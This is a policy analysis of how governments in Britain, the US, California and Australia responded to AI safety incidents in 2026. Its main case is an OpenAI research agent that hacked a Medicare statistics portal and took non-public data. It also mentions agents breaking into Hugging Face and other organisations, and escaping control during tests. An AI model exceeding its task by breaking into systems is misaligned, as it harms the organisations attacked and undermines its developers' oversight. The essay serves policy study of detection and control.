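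Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. But Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI in November 2026, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. British law has therefore gone through three years of warnings without a burst of change. The institute's staff and testing kept growing during those years, so whether British policy looks punctuated depends on whether one counts laws or tests.

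### Two renamings without an incident

On 14 February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name on 3 June, and its new mandate also stressed national security and foreign AI systems.

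Both changes followed a shift in politics, not an AI accident or a finding that the neglected risks had shrunk. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. On 11 February, three days before the British renaming, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that his speech was about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Elections explain the American renaming much better than any theory about signals of danger, and they probably explain part of the British one.

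Changing a body's remit also removes cases from its queue. Nineteen months after the British institute set bias aside, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Among other harms, the report described AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of these harms, but no single body coordinates them. The institute may have been right to specialise, but the government had not given any other body the job of monitoring everything the institute dropped.

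### California, from veto to order

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, and several of them fought it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters story, quotes the veto letter, in which Newsom warned of curtailing innovation but added that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He had experts study the subject, and they reported in June 2025. He signed SB 53, a milder law about transparency, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

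These are moderate steps at fairly short intervals, which counts against the prediction of a long quiet period. The pace then increased. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In September Newsom signed two laws setting standards for outside auditors, though neither required companies to use them.

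On 18 September, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law and listed four to consider: auditors stationed inside AI laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a kill switch, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Outside audits and the kill switch were also in the bill Newsom vetoed almost two years earlier.

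The recommendations, published on 18 November, went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

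No single vivid indicator clearly drove all this. The order cites apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons, agents that hacked companies, and calls from within the industry to slow down. In early September, a researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". But the reasons a governor is willing to cite in a preamble may differ from those that mattered most, and the hacks had captured the public's attention.

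Grok's sexualised images had far more victims than the hacks, but the autumn's proposals are mainly about agents that escape control. This weighting may be sensible, because an escape reveals more about future danger than about present harm. It would be indicator lock only if escapes got more weight than that information justifies.

### The Medicare breach

The lag between an event and a response is easiest to measure in Australia. On 23 November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events.

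| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending hacks the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
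| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 10 November | The government announces an AI safety regulator | 144 |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It took some non-public data from the Medicare portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

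OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office learned of the breach. The company took up to 54 days to find it, in a review covering billions of runs, and at least 29 more to send an email about it. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, as in California, would have shortened the delay by about two weeks, while better monitoring by the company could have shortened it by almost two months.

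The nine-day delay in Australia was a triage problem. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, where the message waited a day and a half for the daily inbox check. After a weekend, staff began to check whether the flaw was real. That check was reasonable, but the AI Safety Institute, which could have helped interpret a report about an agent, wasn't told until day nine. A rule that staff forward any message from a frontier developer to a named official and the institute on the same day would take almost no analyst time.

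Australia's spy agency had co-signed an earlier, more general warning about AI-powered cyber attacks on 23 June, four days after the breach, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026). At that point, nobody in the government knew that Medicare had just suffered such an attack.

The September disclosure had much more visible effects. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations. By the end of the month, the government had ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

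In November Albanese announced a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety standards, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one option, a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

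Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor, and a new regulator would be an over-response to those effects alone. But the breach also showed that an agent with an ordinary research task could hack a government, and that its developer might not notice for weeks. Safety standards for all frontier developers are a defensible response to that risk. The criminal offence is harder to judge because it hasn't been drafted yet.

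The plan is weakest on staff. Prins Ralson, who heads the professional body for Australian technology workers, asked about the people needed to test models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" The AI Safety Institute, whose budget is about $7.5 million a year, would do the independent assessments. If the new duty to report works, the institute or the regulator will have many more incident reports to read.

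### Friction and delay

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 gave every government the same signal on the same day, which makes their response times easier to compare. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service after about 120 days, using powers it already had under EU privacy law. China's rules for generative AI took effect after 258 days, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act after 373 days.

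This is roughly the order we would expect from friction. One regulator with existing powers moved first, and a legislature that had to bargain with 27 national governments moved last. The prediction that later responses are larger is harder to test. The AI Act is the largest of the four, but the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and a long law takes longer to write whatever prompted it.

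The delays in 2026 have been shorter. Newsom's order came 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Australia's announcement came 52 days after the prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach. But executives made both decisions, and they can act without a vote. Australia plans to legislate in 2027, and California's recommendations still need lawmakers' approval. The US Congress had not passed comparable rules by early December. The prediction would be supported if Congress eventually passes a sweeping law, and weakened if it passes a modest one after a long delay.

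OpenAI's change of position is better evidence for how friction works. In Jones and Baumgartner's model, acting becomes easier as a signal grows stronger, partly because opponents become allies. Several large developers fought SB 1047 in 2024, but two years later OpenAI asked for a stronger law and Anthropic's chief executive called for outside monitoring. Companies may also support a narrow rule to avoid a wider one, so their support doesn't show that they have accepted the governor's whole list.

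### What the burst displaced

The clearest example in the record of an incident displacing other work is the pause in testing at Britain's institute after its July accident. But the pause is weak evidence that public attention crowds out other work, because the institute would have had to fix its test environment even without press coverage.

Displacement probably happened elsewhere too. California's agency consulted Cal OES while preparing its recommendations on a 59-day deadline. Australian officials had to review old systems, help with the rapid review and answer questions about the breach. None of these bodies has published how its staff spent their time or what they postponed, so outsiders can't tell whether the displaced work mattered. Extra funding, like the money Britain gave its institute in October, can prevent later displacement, but new analysts take months to hire and train.

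An office could answer much of this question with a few weeks of time records. For example, it could compare the analyst-days it spent on biological risks in June and October, and list the reports that went unread in each month.

### Rules and the last incident

If new rules addressed only the most recent incident, the autumn 2026 proposals would deal almost only with agents that escape and hack other organisations.

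| Proposal | What fits the recent incidents | What goes beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, 21 August | Covers models in training and evaluation that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential data | Very little |
| Newsom's order, 18 September | Widens the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent ones | Auditors in laboratories; independent checks of safety documents |
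| Australia's plan, 10 November | Rapid notification of cyber incidents; possible offence of failing to prevent harm | Safety standards and independent checks for all frontier developers |
| California's recommendations, 18 November | Wider incident reporting; containment and emergency shutdown | Baseline safety standards; power to cap recursive self-improvement |
| House of Commons committee, 18 November | Mandatory incident reporting; controls on internal testing | Irreversible release of models; liability; protection for whistleblowers |

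OpenAI's definition fits most closely. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as covering conduct that could compromise a third party's "confidential information". The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would both probably qualify. The definition would not cover an agent that falsified its developer's logs without touching anyone else's data, or one that sent a false tip to the police.

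Most of the governments' proposals are broader. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* considered whether the government was ready for AI risks in general, even though its title names only one kind of incident. The British committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report, published 36 days later, found ten gaps in British arrangements. Several of these, such as the lack of safeguards for models that nobody can withdraw after release, have little to do with escaped agents.

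The prediction therefore fits the proposals poorly as a whole, though it fits their parts on incident reporting fairly well. Almost none of the proposals are law yet, and legislators may drop the broader parts first because those have the fewest recent examples to support them.

### Bodies that survive

Both institutes founded after the 2023 burst of attention still exist. The British one has been renamed and has outlasted both a change of governing party and the abolition of its parent department. The American one continues even though a president revoked the order behind much of its early work. This agrees with Peters and Hogwood's finding that activity stays higher after public concern has passed.

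However, an institute can survive and still decline. The American centre has lost directors and stopped publishing its research, so an observer who counted only organisations would miss most of its decline. The British institute has grown, but *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation increase. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has to be careful about supporting new duties for them.

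The record is also too short to test the theory properly. Peters and Hogwood followed public bodies over half a century, whereas interest in AI had returned at full strength less than three years after the Bletchley summit. The test would need several years in which hardly anyone wrote about AI safety.

### What the statistics show

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff examined 63 US federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 to study how policymakers came to pay attention to AI. Many of the documents mentioned ethics, but the great majority of the focusing events and indicators they discussed concerned economic benefits and competition between countries. Policymakers could therefore pay attention to AI for years and still neglect evidence of harm.

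*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether the public leads politicians on AI. It compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Public discussion of AI in general, or of its economic side, predicted later attention in Congress, but discussion of its ethics did not.

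Schiff warns that these methods give only limited evidence of causation. The congressional data are also sparse, with little more than one message a day from the whole of Congress. Sending a message takes a politician almost no effort, so a link between the public's messages and politicians' messages may not extend to laws or budgets.

A separate analysis combined worldwide news coverage, Google searches and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. The rise came during the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the data, which fits poorly with the idea that alarm drives regulation. The amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation once the analysis controlled for searches. Its tests could not establish whether public attention leads to regulation or whether both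 grew at the same time.

Counting events may also treat Italy's temporary block and the whole AI Act as one entry each. A count can show that governments became more active after 2022, but not whether they did too much or too little. None of this research covers the incidents of 2026, and Schiff's studies end before the first AI safety institute existed.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The three senior facilitators recalled that government policy was usually slow and more reactive than proactive. They also found that elections disrupted long-term American strategy, which could explain why early action on AI does not always last.

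The games are weak evidence about real governments. The designers built Intelligence Rising partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its rules partly determine how quickly governments can act. The findings also come from the facilitators' memories of almost 200 hours of play. Still, they suggest that people tend to respond late to a crisis even when they know the game is about one.

### Rival explanations

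A burst of activity is proportionate if the danger has grown just as quickly. METR measured a several-fold increase during 2026 in the length of tasks that the best public models can complete, and AI agents started to break into real organisations. A government that weighed every signal perfectly would have done much more in September than in March.

The theory explains a good deal, but not why governments responded differently. Officials in Sacramento and Washington learned of the Hugging Face breach at the same time. Newsom moved towards mandatory safety rules, while Trump wanted faster development and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Because the same danger led to opposite policies, politics must have affected at least one of them.

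Electoral rivalry is an obvious possible explanation in California, where Newsom is a likely presidential contender in 2028 and used the order to criticise the federal government. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, before the order's deadlines of 1 May and 1 December 2027 for setting up the new system of auditors, so the next governor will have to decide how much effort to put into it. Electoral rivalry is a less convincing explanation for the House of Commons committee, whose members come from three parties.

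Lobbying helps to explain why SB 53 was milder than SB 1047. It explains California's recommendations of autumn 2026 less well, since they go far beyond what OpenAI requested. But it is too early to say that the companies have lost, because lobbyists often have more influence over the wording of a bill than over a list of recommendations.

The proposals draw mainly on ideas that already existed. Schiff's 2023 study uses a theory in which problems, solutions and politics develop separately until someone joins them. The kill switch and outside audits had been available since 2024. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on California's recommendations, had argued for years that governments should license private bodies to oversee AI. In Australia, Information Age says the breach gives the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which suggests that plans for it already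 existed.

Ready-made proposals also explain why the new rules fit the last incident less closely than the theory predicts. Officials with 59 days to make recommendations have little time to develop new ideas, so they adopt existing ones. Governments may have acted when they did because of the incidents, but they took much of what they proposed from older arguments.

### Whether to plan around a crisis

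If governments act mainly in bursts and take whatever is ready, people who want better oversight could prepare for the next crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the British foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, makes this argument about international rules. It argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis, though it does not claim that one is desirable. It finds that responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic worked best when they relied on technical experts and on institutions and monitoring that already existed. It concludes that attempts to build these after a crisis are likely to fail.

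Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that relying on a crisis to prompt action is a mistake. Good safeguards may prevent the small harms that would serve as warnings and leave only large ones. Near misses rarely make headlines. Officials may take months to discover that AI played a part in a cyber attack or an epidemic, by which time the public has lost interest. The first event to attract wide attention might also concern a minor problem, such as deepfakes, and lead to rules that suit only that problem. Once politicians have taken sides, a later and more relevant event may change few minds.

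The events of 2026 showed that Leicht was too pessimistic about how much publicity relatively harmless events could attract. The Medicare breach had minor direct effects, but a prime minister described it at the United Nations within two weeks of OpenAI's email. There was also more than one chance to act, since Newsom reconsidered in 2026 what he had vetoed in 2024. But Leicht was right about detection. Services Australia did not notice the hack for 83 days, and knew an AI agent was responsible only because OpenAI told it.

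Leicht compares a badly prepared response to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. The kill switch could have a similar weakness. Britain's institute took up to three days to notice that its agents were attacking outsiders, and OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach. In both cases, the delay came from not knowing that anything was wrong, so a faster way to switch off a model would have made almost no difference. A kill switch could still be vital against an agent that keeps running after people have noticed it. But if legislators adopt one without better monitoring, they will leave the harder problem of detection unsolved.

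Chatham House and Leicht both support preparation, and disagree mainly about how much to rely on a crisis. Leicht particularly wants groups to get better at tracing harm to AI and to form wider coalitions. Chatham House's advice to build monitoring before a crisis would help even if no crisis came, which answers much of Leicht's objection. Chatham House's larger claim, that a crisis could produce binding international rules, remains untested. The Medicare breach crossed a border, but Australia's main response was a national regulator. The House of Commons committee is now collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain can secure during its 2027 G20 presidency.

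An oversight body can prepare for future requests for recommendations with little extra work. After each investigation, an analyst could spend half a day recording which information the office could not get, which power it lacked and what difference either would have made. At forty cases a year, this would take 20 analyst-days. When a minister asks for recommendations within two months, the office could draw on all forty cases instead of only the one in the news.
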